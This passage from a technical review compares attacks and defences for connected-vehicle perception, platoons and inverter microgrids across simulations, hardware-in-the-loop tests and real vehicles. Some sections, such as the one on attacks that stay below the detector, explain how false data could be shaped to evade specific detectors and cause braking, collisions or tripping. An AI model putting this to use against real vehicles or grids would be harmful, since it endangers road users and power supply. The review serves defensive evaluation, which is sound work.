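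The simulation also showed how a false message can affect cars that never receive it. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car behind it began to move. That car truthfully reported its own movement, and a third car started to move in response. A defence that checks only for false messages would not flag the second car's message.

Other platforms cover parts of this chain. According to Gaber and colleagues, the VeReMi datasets contain recorded messages for testing detectors, so a car's reaction cannot change later events. F2MD simulates attacks, their detection and the reporting of suspicious vehicles. VASP offers 68 attacks on North American message formats, and Simutack combines false messages with satellite spoofing and camera blinding.

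### Driving software built as one model

These results all come from software with separate steps or from simple controllers. Newer systems, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao exclude from their study, often use a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Such a system may have no separate tracker for PosePert to mislead, but it may also lack the separate safety margins that stopped some of the attacks.

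Researchers have started to attack these systems in closed-loop tests, but mainly through the car's own sensors. *AD²* (2026) attacks the visual perception of several such systems without access to their internal workings and proposes a detector. It notes that few earlier studies had examined their robustness in closed-loop driving. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops image changes that people cannot notice, and lists noise sent over V2X networks among the possible threats. PosePert's results cannot be assumed to hold for these systems, because its half-metre shifts caused braking only after a separate tracker and predictor had turned them into a lane change.

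## Microgrid simulations and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Microgrid simulations are also closed-loop. A false signal changes what the inverters do, which changes the voltages and currents measured next. The simulations cover behaviour that the formulas for false corrections leave out, such as fast electrical transients, delayed messages and inverters that reach their limits.

### The usual test

Researchers usually simulate an islanded microgrid, meaning one disconnected from the main grid, because its inverters must hold the voltage and frequency by themselves. Most tests use four to ten inverters. The program solves the equations for each inverter's droop controller, inner voltage and current loops, and output filter, along with those for the power lines and loads. Each run begins in normal operation, and at a set time the program adds a false signal to the secondary control layer. It then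 records the frequency, voltage and power of each inverter.

The length of a simulation limits which effects can appear. Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, simulated 1.2 seconds at a time, with the controllers acting every 5 milliseconds. *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* used steps of 2 microseconds, short enough to capture the switching of the inverters' transistors, but each run lasted only one second. Vaishnav and colleagues simulated more than 70 seconds. All of these runs are too short to show the slow drift calculated earlier, which takes more than eight minutes to push the frequency past its half-hertz limit.

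### What hardware-in-the-loop adds

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real controllers to a power system simulated in real time. Liu and colleagues built such a testbed at the University of Sheffield for a direct-current microgrid with six units. A real-time simulator ran the microgrid's circuits, all the primary controllers and three of the six secondary controllers. The other three secondary controllers and the defence under test ran on Raspberry Pi single-board computers, which exchanged data with the simulator over Modbus every 10 milliseconds. Messages between the Raspberry Pis passed through a network emulator, where the researchers altered them.

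A hardware-in-the-loop test mainly adds realistic timing. An ordinary simulation can pause the microgrid while a defence computes, but a real-time simulator keeps running, so a slow defence acts on old data. Liu and colleagues' defence usually took less than 0.005 milliseconds per step and at most about 0.1 milliseconds, far less than the 10 milliseconds between messages. The test also sends the messages through a real communication protocol.

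The power electronics are still simulated. An overloaded inverter in the simulator does not heat up, and it disconnects only if someone has programmed it to. Using a real-time simulator does not by itself make a test hardware-in-the-loop. *Intelligent Anomaly Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Inverter-based Systems* (Khan, Ahmed and Beg, 2021) tests a neural-network controller on such a simulator but describes no separate controller hardware.

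### Where the false signal enters

Liu and colleagues identify five places where an attacker can alter data. Three are in secondary control: the messages between neighbouring inverters, the measurements an inverter passes to its own secondary controller, and the set-point command the controller issues. The other two are the measurements and the command inside the fast primary loop.

Each test targets a different part of the secondary layer, and together they cover most of it. Shereen and colleagues falsified the inverters' own voltage and frequency readings. Khan and colleagues altered the voltage values that one inverter exchanged with its neighbours, and Vaishnav and colleagues altered reports of frequency and power. The 2026 classification study changed the correction signals that reached one inverter in a ring of ten. Ding and colleagues falsified reports of how far each unit had moved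 from its scheduled output.

The attacker's entry point determines which defence can work. Liu and colleagues calculate a neighbour's true voltage from the current on the connecting power line, which lets them correct false messages. They expect the same method to work for false measurements sent to the secondary controller, because a neighbour can estimate the true voltage there too. It would not work inside the primary loop, because an estimate sent over the network may arrive too late. Other methods handle false commands, but they need true measurements.

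### Signal shapes and their effects

The 2026 classification study tested the widest range of signals on one microgrid. It shows the effects as curves and gives few numbers. The last column of the table is a judgement based on those curves and the earlier formulas, not a result from the study.

| False signal | What it alters | Effect on the attacked inverter | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
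| Constant offset | Voltage and frequency corrections | Voltage, frequency, active and reactive power all move away from normal | Unequal loading, or tripping if the offset is large |
| Ramp | Frequency correction | Active power drifts steadily and the voltage becomes distorted | Tripping if the ramp continues |
| Slow ramp | Voltage correction | Reactive power shifts slightly but persistently | Unequal loading at first |
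| Oscillation | Voltage and frequency corrections | Reactive power oscillates around a shifted value | Unequal loading and extra strain |
| Small matched signals on several inverters | Voltage and frequency corrections | Active power stays close to normal | Unequal loading |
| Frozen value | Frequency correction | Voltage oscillates with higher peaks | Possible tripping |

Vaishnav and colleagues attacked four inverters, which normally ran at 50 hertz, with false signals that changed with the microgrid's state. When false frequency reports began, the frequency of all four inverters fell together to about 47 hertz. Twenty seconds later, false power reports began as well, and the frequency rose to 47.4 hertz, but the inverters shared the load less evenly. Attacks on two quantities can therefore partly cancel each other in one measurement while doing more harm in another.

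Liu and colleagues attacked every communication link of a simulated 16-unit direct-current microgrid with oscillating and triangular signals. The units' currents moved up to 5 amperes away from their proper shares, a large error given that the resistive load at each unit draws only about 4 amperes at the microgrid's 40 volts. Khan and colleagues added a false signal half the size of the true voltage value, either constant or oscillating 60 times a second. The conventional controller did not return to normal operation in either case.

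None of these studies replayed old messages to the secondary controller, but the earlier formulas indicate what would happen. An old correction stays right until the load changes, so a replay has no effect at first. Suppose four inverters run at 60% load and one starts to receive an old correction from one neighbour. If the load then rises to 90%, the frequency settles about 0.03 hertz too low, and that inverter supplies about 6 percentage points less of its rating than the others. A replay on a single link is therefore a weak attack unless the load changes a lot, and it is mainly useful for hiding something else.

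*A Single-Point Measurement Framework for Robust Cyber-Attack Diagnosis in Smart Microgrids* (2025) tests a program that looks for broken transistor switches in four simulated inverters, using one set of voltage and power readings. The attacker replays old, normal readings while a switch is broken. The program still identified the right condition in 95.7% of cases, compared with 96.7% without an attack. The replay probably covered only part of the program's 0.2-second window, since a full replay would have left no trace of the fault. The program had also been trained on replays. The paper is a weak source, since it still has placeholder text where the author names should be.

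### Tripping protection or shifting load

A protection relay disconnects a unit when the voltage, frequency or current at that unit goes outside set limits. It does not compare units, so it will not react to unfair load sharing until a unit overloads. The simulations described here do not appear to include relays, so any claim about whether an attack would trip them is an inference.

The fall to 47 hertz would almost certainly cause generators to disconnect. The 3-hertz drop is six times the half-hertz allowance, and generators on 50-hertz grids typically disconnect if the frequency stays at around 47 to 47.5 hertz. Once one unit disconnects, the others have to carry its load, which can overload them too.

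Ding and colleagues tested a microgrid that combines grid-forming inverters, which hold the voltage and frequency, with grid-following inverters, which deliver a scheduled amount of power and have strict limits. When the load rose, two grid-following units reached their limit of 0.5 megawatts. A conventional controller kept commanding more power from them, and the grid-forming units overcompensated with a sudden surge in charging power. They say such a surge would probably trip relays and cause a blackout in a real microgrid. The test included false messages, but the surge came from the way the controller handled the limits.

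The slow ramp and the small matched signals have less dramatic effects. Each inverter's readings stay near normal, but some inverters immediately carry more load than they should. The microgrid also loses reserve, because those inverters reach their limits sooner when the load next rises.

### Worst-case attacks on learned controllers

Shereen and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the most harmful signal, whereas researchers chose the shapes of the attacks above in advance. Their targets included controllers trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each inverter has its own neural network that learns by trial and error. Each network's reward was highest when its inverter's voltage was close to nominal, turned negative when the voltage was more than 5% off, and fell sharply beyond 20%.

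The researchers modeled the attack as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe someone who acts repeatedly, affects what happens next and sees only part of the situation. Every 5 milliseconds, the attacker reads the true and falsified voltages and frequencies of the inverters it can listen to, but not the currents and loads elsewhere. It then chooses how much to falsify each reading, up to 10% for voltage and 1% for frequency. Its reward is the negative of the controllers' total reward.

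The attacker cannot train on the real microgrid, so it trains for 20,000 runs on a simulated copy. Building the copy requires knowing the properties of the lines, filters and droop controllers. The attacker may not know which secondary controller the operator uses, so the researchers also trained attacks against one controller and used them on another.

The table gives the largest voltage deviation as a share of nominal voltage, averaged over the four inverters and 50 runs. PPO and A2C are methods of training the learned controllers. The filtered controller discards unusually high or low values from neighbours.

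| Attack trained against | Used on conventional | Used on filtered | Used on PPO | Used on A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16.6% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Filtered | 16.9% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| PPO | 14.3% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| A2C | 14.4% | 11.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% |

The learned controllers did better than the conventional controller in every row. Random false readings degraded the conventional controller more than the optimised attack degraded the learned ones. Falsifying the readings of two inverters was almost as harmful as falsifying all four.

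However, attacks trained against the learned controllers were not the most harmful. An attack trained on PPO itself moved the voltage by 4.8%, inside the 5% band, while one trained on the conventional controller moved it by 6.6%, outside it. Shereen and colleagues suggest that the learned controllers respond more randomly, which makes it harder to train an attack on them. A better search might find more harmful signals, so the figures for the learned controllers are lower limits on the damage.

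The learned controllers also have an easier task in this comparison. The conventional controller tries to both hold the voltage and share reactive power, and these goals conflict, whereas the learned controllers are rewarded only for voltage. They use only their own inverter's readings, so an attacker has no messages from neighbours to falsify. They also choose each new voltage set-point from the two latest readings, while the conventional controller keeps adjusting its set-point for as long as a reading is wrong. This may explain why a 10% falsification moved the conventional controller's voltage by almost 17%. Shereen and colleagues did not compare how evenly the controllers shared reactive power.

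The study covers a single four-inverter microgrid and applies learning only to voltage control. All versions used the same conventional frequency controller. The study is good evidence that this conventional controller magnifies false readings, but not that learning itself makes a controller safer.

### Filtered and trust-weighted consensus in test

The filtered controller in the table follows the same principle as W-MSR. Filtering reduced the worst deviation only from 16.9% to 13.3%, but this was not a fair test because the network of four inverters has too few links to meet the filter's connectivity condition. Each inverter in effect discarded all its neighbours' values and relied on its own readings, which the attacker had falsified too. Using the filter also requires knowing the number of attacked units in advance.

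Ding and colleagues test a softer approach, in which each unit gives less weight to reports that differ from its own value. They simulate five units, with false data on randomly chosen links, a 10% chance of losing each message and delays of up to 20 milliseconds. The units compare their changes in output as a share of scheduled output. If the load rises and every unit raises its output by 10%, a unit scheduled for 0.8 megawatts adds 0.08 and one scheduled for 0.4 adds 0.04. When a message is lost, a neural network predicts its content from earlier messages.

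When a grid-following unit reaches its physical limit, the controller has the grid-forming units leave that unit's value out of their averages and take over the rest of the load. In islanded operation, the units' relative changes stayed within 0.15 of each other with this rule, compared with 0.68 without it. With the main grid connected, they stayed within 0.09 with the rule and 0.41 without it.

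The researchers switched off only the rule for limits in the comparison, so these figures show the value of that rule but not how much harm the false data would have done without the trust weights. The simulation also places no limit on the grid-forming units' power, so they could always make up the shortfall. Real grid-forming units may reach their limits too.

### Subtracting the false data after an alarm

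In the simulation of the 16-unit microgrid, Liu and colleagues' defence raised no alarm when two units joined, or when the load later changed at eight units, including those two. When the attack then began on all links at once, the defence started correcting the messages almost immediately. Its estimate of the false data was off by up to 0.5 at first, but the error soon fell below 0.05.

The researchers used 26 current sensors for the 16 units and estimated the remaining line currents from load forecasts. When the forecasts were within 1% of the true load, the units shared the load correctly again. With forecast errors of 10% and 20%, the currents fluctuated visibly and remained off their proper shares by up to 0.5 amperes, a tenth of the error without a defence.

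A microgrid with fewer sensors can split into smaller groups when attacked. Liu and colleagues showed this with four groups, which need 20 sensors in total. The microgrid disconnects five power lines, and each group then shares its own load. However, a group with spare power can no longer help one that is short.

The hardware-in-the-loop test compared the newer method with an older one that infers the false value from how quickly the voltage changes. The older method took about five seconds to estimate a constant false value, and by then the voltages had moved about 2 volts from normal and stayed there. It failed against an oscillating signal, which changes too fast for it to follow. The newer method corrected both without a noticeable delay. It also handled oscillating and rectangular signals that switched on and off on two links at once. These results assume that the attacker cannot alter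 the current sensors.

### A hidden second layer

Vaishnav and colleagues' hidden layer of virtual inverters works without an alarm. With it in place, the attack that had pulled the frequency down to 47 hertz caused only a temporary deviation. The frequency returned to near 50 hertz after about five seconds, and the inverters shared power properly again after about 1.5 seconds.

The researchers then raised two of the five loads by 50% during an attack and lowered them later. The inverters returned to the correct frequency within ten seconds and shared the new load in the correct proportions.

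The hidden layer can also identify a false message, because it gives each inverter a second way to get its neighbours' frequencies and an attack makes the two values disagree. The researchers falsified the frequency sent over one link by about 0.3 hertz, detected the mismatch and removed the link. The four inverters form a ring, so the other three links still connected them all.

The researchers suggest keeping attackers out of the second layer with techniques such as software-defined networking, which lets an operator run isolated networks on shared equipment. That may keep out an intruder on the ordinary network, but an insider who controls an inverter might also control its virtual counterpart.

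### Neural networks that replace the controller

Khan and colleagues replaced the secondary voltage controller of one inverter with a neural network that has a single hidden layer of ten units and outputs the voltage set-point. They trained it on simulated data from normal operation and from attacks, including sudden load changes. The network kept the voltage, current and power within normal limits under both the constant and the oscillating attack, while the conventional controller failed under both. The paper reports these results as curves, without error figures.

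The network had been trained on both types of attack, and the researchers note that it works only with the control mechanism used in training. Its inputs are also unclear. The paper lists seven: three voltage values, the same three values under attack, and the reference voltage. An inverter in operation would not have both the true and the false values, and if it did, it could use the true ones.

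Liu and colleagues object more broadly to methods that learn replacement values from data alone, because those values may violate the physics of the microgrid, and using them could then make the attack worse.

### Detecting attacks with a classifier

The classification study detects attacks but does not correct them. It uses LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, to identify the type of attack, if any, from 38 values covering the voltages, currents, frequencies and powers of all ten inverters at a single moment. The model assigned 99.72% of the test samples to the correct one of seven categories (normal operation or one of the six signals in the table). A version one-eighth the size was just as accurate.

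This figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new attack. The researchers ran one simulation for each category and split the samples randomly between training and testing. Samples were 2 microseconds apart, so most test samples had almost identical neighbours in the training data. A stricter test would train on some runs and test on others, with different attack sizes, start times and loads.

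The labels are also a problem. The paper describes labeling each sample by the name of its source file, but the attacks started partway through the runs. In the constant-offset example, the attack began 0.7 seconds into a one-second run, so labels taken from file names would count the first 0.7 seconds of normal operation as an attack.

A second model, which only had to tell attacks from normal operation, was less accurate, at 94.8%. It missed fewer than 1% of the attack samples, so it must have raised false alarms on more than 5% of the normal ones. At ten checks a second, that is at least one every two seconds on average. None of the reported runs includes a change in load, the most common harmless event that could be mistaken for an attack.

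### How the defences compare

The studies use different microgrids and attacks, so their figures don't support a ranking. The table compares what each one tested.

| Defence | False signals in the test | Were they in the training data? | Time to recover | Ordinary changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: subtract after an alarm | Constant, oscillating, triangular, rectangular | No training | Almost immediate | Load changes, new units and a 10% change in source voltage, all without false alarms |
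| Vaishnav and colleagues: hidden layer | Signals that depend on frequency and power | No training | About 5 seconds, or up to 10 when loads also change | Two loads rise and fall by half |
| Khan and colleagues: neural-network controller | Constant and oscillating | Yes | Curves only | Load steps in the training data |
| Classification study: decision trees | Six signals | Yes | Detects only | None reported |
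| Ding and colleagues: trust weights and limits | False data on random links | Predictor for lost messages only | Not reported separately | Steep load changes throughout |

Recovery time matters because relays have their own delays. A five-second recovery is useful if the frequency stays within the relays' limits throughout, but if it first falls to 47 hertz, units may disconnect before the defence has finished.

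Liu and colleagues present the most complete test of how a defence handles ordinary operation, since theirs had to distinguish attacks from three kinds of harmless change. But their microgrid runs on direct current and has no frequency to regulate, so the result does not apply directly to alternating-current microgrids.

### Attacks that stay below the detector

None of these defences was tested against an attacker who designed the signal to evade it. The classification study describes its small matched signals as a stealth attack, but its classifier was trained on them.

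Liu and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the largest residual that measurement noise can cause, so smaller false values can go undetected. In their simulation, the residual sometimes fell below the threshold when an on-and-off signal was small, which would have stopped the alarm. They therefore keep the alarm active until ten samples in a row look normal.

A large false value can also go undetected if the attacker knows the equipment. In the 16-unit simulation, each unit's current flows through a filter with a resistance of 0.2 ohms. An attacker could raise a neighbour's reported current by 5 amperes and lower its reported voltage by 1 volt. These false values are consistent with each other, because a unit that really supplied 5 amperes more would lose 5 × 0.2 = 1 volt more in its filter. The observer is designed to work without load data, so it cannot distinguish the attack from a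 real increase in load. If the attacker introduces both changes gradually and keeps them consistent, the residual does not reveal the attack, and the secondary controller shares the load according to a current that is 5 amperes too high.

The calculation from the power-line current would reveal the missing volt, but the defence runs it only after an alarm. Running it continuously would fix this wherever the microgrid has a line sensor, and would take little computing time.

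The search by Shereen and colleagues could test detectors in the same way. Their attacker can only send false readings of limited size, but it faces no detector. If it also lost reward whenever it set off an alarm, it would learn to look for the most harmful signal that a given detector misses. The researchers list evaluating detectors as future work.

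## Tests on real vehicles and real inverters

Physical tests include effects that simulations simplify or leave out, such as noisy laser scans, lost radio messages, late computations, and motors and inverters that can't deliver every output a controller commands. Researchers rarely test false data on physical equipment because the equipment is expensive and a successful attack could damage it. In *On the Assessment of Cyber Risks and Attack Surfaces*, Gupta, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) rate ways to test microgrids by cost, fidelity (how closely a test resembles a real system) and coverage (how many conditions a researcher can test safely).

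| Type of test | Real equipment | Cost | Fidelity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | Low | Low | High |
| Controller hardware-in-the-loop | Controller | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Power hardware-in-the-loop | Controller and one power device | High | Moderate, but closer to reality | Moderate |
| Power testbed | Scaled-down power equipment | High | Moderate, but closer to reality | Low |
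| Full system | Everything | High | High | Low |

The most realistic tests on cars cover only a few staged situations, so they can show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

### Recorded drives at Mcity

At Mcity, Zhang, Jin and colleagues equipped three Lincoln cars with 32-beam laser scanners, satellite positioning and V2X radios. One car played the attacker, one the victim and one an honest collaborator, while one or two ordinary cars served as objects to detect. They staged four traffic scenes: a right turn on green, a left turn across traffic, a right turn at a T-junction, and a car pulling out of a parking place into a lane. In each scene, one attack inserted a false car to make the victim stop, and another removed a real car to cause a collision.

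The result was eight five-second recordings, 400 frames in total. The table compares the attacks on these recordings with the same attacks on simulated data.

| Attack | Simulated data: successful cases | Mcity: successful frames |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, insertion | 86.0% | 87% |
| Early fusion, removal | 87.3% | 79% |
| Intermediate fusion, insertion | 90.0% | 92% |
| Intermediate fusion, removal | 99.3% | 95% |

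The results are close, but each Mcity figure comes from only four recordings. The gap of eight percentage points for removal under early fusion is about 17 frames, or less than two seconds of one recording. The researchers had also fine-tuned the detection models on simulated data altered to resemble the Mcity scanners, so the test doesn't show how the attack would work on a model not adapted to real sensors.

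The recordings do show that an attack can last long enough to matter. When the victim pulled out of the parking place, the attack on early fusion hid an approaching car for the first 45 frames. It failed in the last five because the approaching car had moved too far from the attacker, but by then it was too late to avoid that car, and the Baidu Apollo driving software reported a collision. The attack on intermediate fusion hid the same car in 96% of frames. In the right turn described earlier, where the attack on early fusion made Apollo plan to stop for crossing traffic, the attack on intermediate fusion put a false obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

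Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the attacks produced the intended stop or collision in all the scenarios. They tested the attacks by altering the recordings afterwards and running the driving software on the result, so no car braked or crashed, and no false messages were sent by radio. The paper's claim that the attacks run in real time refers to computing speed. For example, a computer installed in a car needed 54 milliseconds to trace the false laser points.

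### What the defence changed

CAD, the group's defence based on occupancy maps, flagged 85.3% of all perception errors in the Mcity recordings, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. In simulation, it had flagged between 38% and 81%, depending on the attack. Most of the errors it missed in simulation involved distant cars that the detector would miss even without an attack, and the Mcity scenes probably contained fewer of these.

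In the right turn, the false car was in the victim's blind spot but within view of the honest third car, and CAD raised the alarm when the false car was 15 metres from the victim. Without the third car, CAD would have had no data to contradict the attacker. In the parking scene, the victim's own scanner recorded points from the hidden car, and the warning came 2.1 seconds before the collision.

According to the main text, the warnings in the other scenarios came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking, but the appendix gives 1.5 seconds as the average. If it is an average, some warnings came with less notice. A 1.5-second warning would usually be enough in town, because a car travelling below 86 kilometres an hour that immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in less than the distance it would otherwise cover in that time.

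However, Zhang, Jin and colleagues don't report a run in which Apollo acted on the warnings, so the tests show early detection but don't show that it prevents collisions. The right reaction also depends on the warning. Braking is safe if a car is missing from the detections, but if a detected car seems to be false, avoiding an unnecessary stop means driving towards it, which is dangerous if the warning is wrong.

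### Doubts about the realism of the tests

Zhang and Mao, who had worked on the Mcity tests, later argued in *Stealthy Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024) that the real-world threat had not been adequately evaluated, because earlier attacks made no attempt to get past existing defences and researchers chose the scenes by hand. A real attacker would have to decide when and where to attack while traffic moves, without knowing what will happen next.

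An early version of PosePert, the attack that shifts a real car's apparent position, more than tripled the error of the victim's trajectory predictions and led to hard braking in 26% to 28% of cases, but it was tested only on simulated data. The later version was also tested in a closed-loop simulation and on real recordings. Zhang, Zhang and Mao state that they attacked no deployed driving system and no real road user. The attacker's choice of moment has therefore been tested in simulation, but not on a road.

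The papers also differ on how large an error CAD would tolerate. Zhang and Mao put its threshold at about 0.8 square metres, about half the lower of the two figures that Zhang, Zhang and Mao give. Shifting a 4-metre car sideways by 20 centimetres is enough to reach 0.8 square metres. Zhang, Jin and colleagues put the positioning error of modern cars below 10 centimetres, but the measurements of two honest cars could still differ by almost 20 centimetres if their errors were in opposite directions. A threshold that low might therefore cause false alarms in normal traffic, and only tests with real positioning errors can show how many.

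### Physical objects in front of real scanners

TrustFlip, the attack that makes an honest car look dishonest, needs a physical object. Liu, Wang and colleagues hand-built full-size versions of two of their three shapes, without the final computer-optimised details, and scanned them on a closed road with all vehicles stationary.

One test object was a pair of parallel boards, held up by supports too thin for the scanner to resolve, and the other was an ordinary car with a panel mounted behind it. The detector missed both objects from behind but found both from the side, so they produced the disagreement that the attack needs despite their rough construction.

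The researchers did not test whether a defence would then penalise an honest car in real traffic. The third shape, a car body with a reshaped rear, had worked best against MATE and MADE, but the researchers built it only as a 1:35 scale model. A scan of the model from behind showed a clear object, which confirms that the shape can be manufactured but not that a detector would miss a full-size version.

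### Simulated data and real recordings

Liu, Wang and colleagues also placed virtual versions of the objects in V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings. With the reshaped car body, MATE penalised the honest car in 55% of cases, compared with 88% in simulation. With an ordinary car, it did so in 28% of cases, compared with 13% in simulation. The attack therefore raised the rate by 27 percentage points on real data and 75 in simulation. MATE needs to track an object over ten frames, and noisy real detections interrupt those tracks. MADE has no such requirement, and the attack raised its rate by 35 points on real data and 42 in simulation.

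PosePert lost even more of its effect, making 7% to 11% of driving scenes dangerous instead of 25% to 50%. But real data don't always weaken an attack. GenComm, one of the designs for cars with different models, lost most of its accuracy only on the real recordings. Simulated results can overstate or understate an attack's effect, and noise can hurt the defence as well as the attacker.

### Four robot cars in a platoon

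Lyons and colleagues tested their attack-resistant platoon controller on four small robot cars. Each robot measured its distance to the one ahead with a laser scanner and received that robot's acceleration over Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi link had real delays and lost messages, but it differs from the radio that cars use. The robots drove at 1 metre per second with a target gap of half a metre, and could accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared.

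When the leader sped up and slowed down in normal driving, the radio data reduced the variation in the gap behind it from 9 to 6 centimetres. The smallest gap was 25 centimetres without the data and 30 with it, so the robots strayed well off their target gap even without an attack.

With the attack detector off, the researchers then sent the second robot false accelerations that switched between the maximum and minimum every five seconds. The robot moved closer to the leader and fell back again, but did not hit it. With the detector on, the robot identified the attack within a few seconds and stopped using the radio data. The other robots then overtook the compromised leader, which ended up at the back, where no robot depended on its messages.

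The researchers had tuned the detector on data from the same attack, which made the test easy. They also warn that detection works badly if a car doesn't accurately produce the acceleration its controller commands, because the ordinary error then hides the attack. A simulation that assumes the car follows commands instantly and exactly can't reveal this problem.

Simulations of the same controller used 11 cars travelling at 90 kilometres an hour with gaps of 6 metres. Every car received false acceleration data and no detector was running, but none of the 3,000 runs ended in a collision, even when the leader braked as hard as it could at the end. Before that stop, the smallest gap was 4 metres. A rival controller designed to withstand attacks also kept the cars apart during the attack, but scored 0% for safety in the emergency stop.

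The controller prevented collisions in both the robot tests and the simulations, but the robots had a much easier task. A robot at 1 metre per second needs half a metre to stop, which equals its target gap. The simulated cars need about 40 metres to stop and had a gap of 6 metres. The robot test is therefore good evidence that the method works with real sensors and delays, but weak evidence that it would prevent a crash on a motorway.

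### Microgrid experiments with simulated power

Papers on microgrids often use the word "experimental" for tests in which only the controller is real. *Exposing the Invisible* (2026) ran an inverter's controller on a separate computer and emulated the power system. Its attack changed the settings of the software that keeps the inverter synchronised with the grid. *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (2026) falsified the power set-points of four inverters in a similar setup. False commands to the inverter that its analysis had identified as the most vulnerable made the whole microgrid unstable. Full control of an arbitrary inverter's commands was not enough to do this.

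Gupta and colleagues, from Aalborg University and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, built a testbed with a real automation controller, real network switches and standard communication protocols, but ran the four inverters in a real-time simulator. The attacker falsified the reference frequency. The microgrid seemed to behave normally while the false value was small, but could not hold its frequency when the value grew. The paper shows this as a curve and does not state the size of the deviation. The controller link delivered all 133 messages in a sample, so the test did not include lost messages.

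### Real power equipment under false data

*Real-Time Simulation of a Resilient Control Center for Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2024) connected a physical amplifier and an electronic load of about 600 watts to a simulated microgrid. The attacker falsified the status of the closed circuit breaker to the main grid. The control centre then unnecessarily disconnected a controllable load while the battery was at 36% charge. When the paper's detection method was running, the load stayed connected.

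*Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024) describes a laboratory in Aachen with equipment closer to the size of a real neighbourhood grid. The laboratory has solar inverters of 12 and 36 kilowatts, three battery inverters of 5 kilovolt-amperes each, and three heating loads of up to 20 kilowatts that represent a residential street. The researchers compared attacks on this equipment with simulated ones. They also measured the network delay to the larger solar inverter's control device, which a simulation would otherwise have to assume.

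*A cyber-physical digital twin approach to replicating realistic multi-stage cyberattacks* (2024) tested false set-points on commercial inverters. About 200 seconds into the run, manipulated commands that came through the link from the control centre increased the charging power of a battery inverter. The test shows that a commercial inverter can follow a false command, but not how a false value would spread among inverters that agree on their set-points by consensus.

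### Delays and lost messages without an attacker

Real communication networks also disturb microgrids even without an attack. Gomez Anccas, MacPherson and colleagues (2026) measured this in Hamburg with two real 15-kilowatt grid-forming inverters (*Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress*). The inverters exchanged readings five times a second and adjusted their voltages to supply equal reactive power.

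Even with identical settings, the two inverters' reactive power differed by about 50 volt-amperes reactive (VAr) because of small differences in their hardware. When the researchers suddenly changed the reactive power by 4,000 VAr, the gap grew to as much as 414 VAr, and the outputs took 1.74 seconds to converge again. A simulation with identical inverters would miss the permanent difference, and a detector has to tolerate both the permanent and the temporary one.

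Losing 3% of messages had no noticeable effect, because each inverter kept using the last value it had received. Delays mattered much more, although sharing still worked with delays of up to 90 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, the result depended on the gain, which sets how strongly the controller corrects an error. With a low gain, the inverters still agreed, but slowly. With a medium gain, the system oscillated and settled at a slightly lower voltage. With a high gain, the sharing error persisted and the voltage moved far from normal. The limit between 90 and 100 milliseconds reported in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the higher gains.

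An attacker could cause the same trouble by delaying messages without changing them. The network in this test encrypted and authenticated its messages, but neither measure prevents delays.

Gomez Anccas and colleagues didn't test false data, but its effect can be calculated from their control law. If one inverter receives reports from the other that are 400 VAr too high, its controller pushes it toward supplying 200 VAr more than its fair share, while the other inverter's controller, with true data, acts to restore equality. The two settle 200 VAr apart, and both voltage corrections keep growing because nothing pulls the average voltage back. With the researchers' preferred gain of 0.003, each voltage drifts by 0.003 × 400/4 = 0.3 volts a second, or a tenth of the nominal peak voltage of 325 volts in under two minutes. The gap between the inverters would be smaller than the one that followed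 the ordinary load change, so a detector would have to check whether it closes within a few seconds.

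## Deployed systems: safeguards in use and recorded incidents

Most connected cars on public roads broadcast only their own state, which is much simpler data than the cars in the benchmark studies exchange. North American cars use the Basic Safety Message, which carries the sender's position, speed, heading and brake status ten times a second, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026). European cars send a similar message at most ten times a second, and a separate one for events such as a breakdown. An insider can falsify all of these values, as in the platoon simulations.

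### What is on the road in 2026

Newer standards add data on the objects that a sender's sensors have detected. The European standards body ETSI calls its version the Collective Perception Message, and the engineering association SAE International has a counterpart for North America. Both support late fusion, and neither carries the feature maps that most of the benchmark attacks alter.

Production cars already send position messages. By Volkswagen's count, more than two million cars in Europe have its Car2X radio (CleanTechnica, 2025). These cars warn the driver of hazards out of sight, such as a broken-down vehicle after a blind bend (Neacsu, *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*). A false message would therefore produce a false warning, and the driver would decide whether to brake.

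China had about two million passenger cars with V2X radios by August 2026, compared with 61 million that can steer and brake under driver supervision, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026). TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports more than 11,000 roadside units there and radios in about 4% of vehicles in 2025, and forecasts about 25% by 2030 if the government makes the radios mandatory. A draft national standard would require them in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect, according to etnet's *車輛上路傳將強制安裝C-V2X，知情人士：已啟動強標制定工作*.

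The United States is at an earlier stage. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026) announced that in January 2026 its roadside unit became the first certified under the country's 2025 radio rules. Federally supported sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah were still completing readiness demonstrations, according to MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026). The same release describes draft rules in India that would require vehicle-to-vehicle radios from October 2028.

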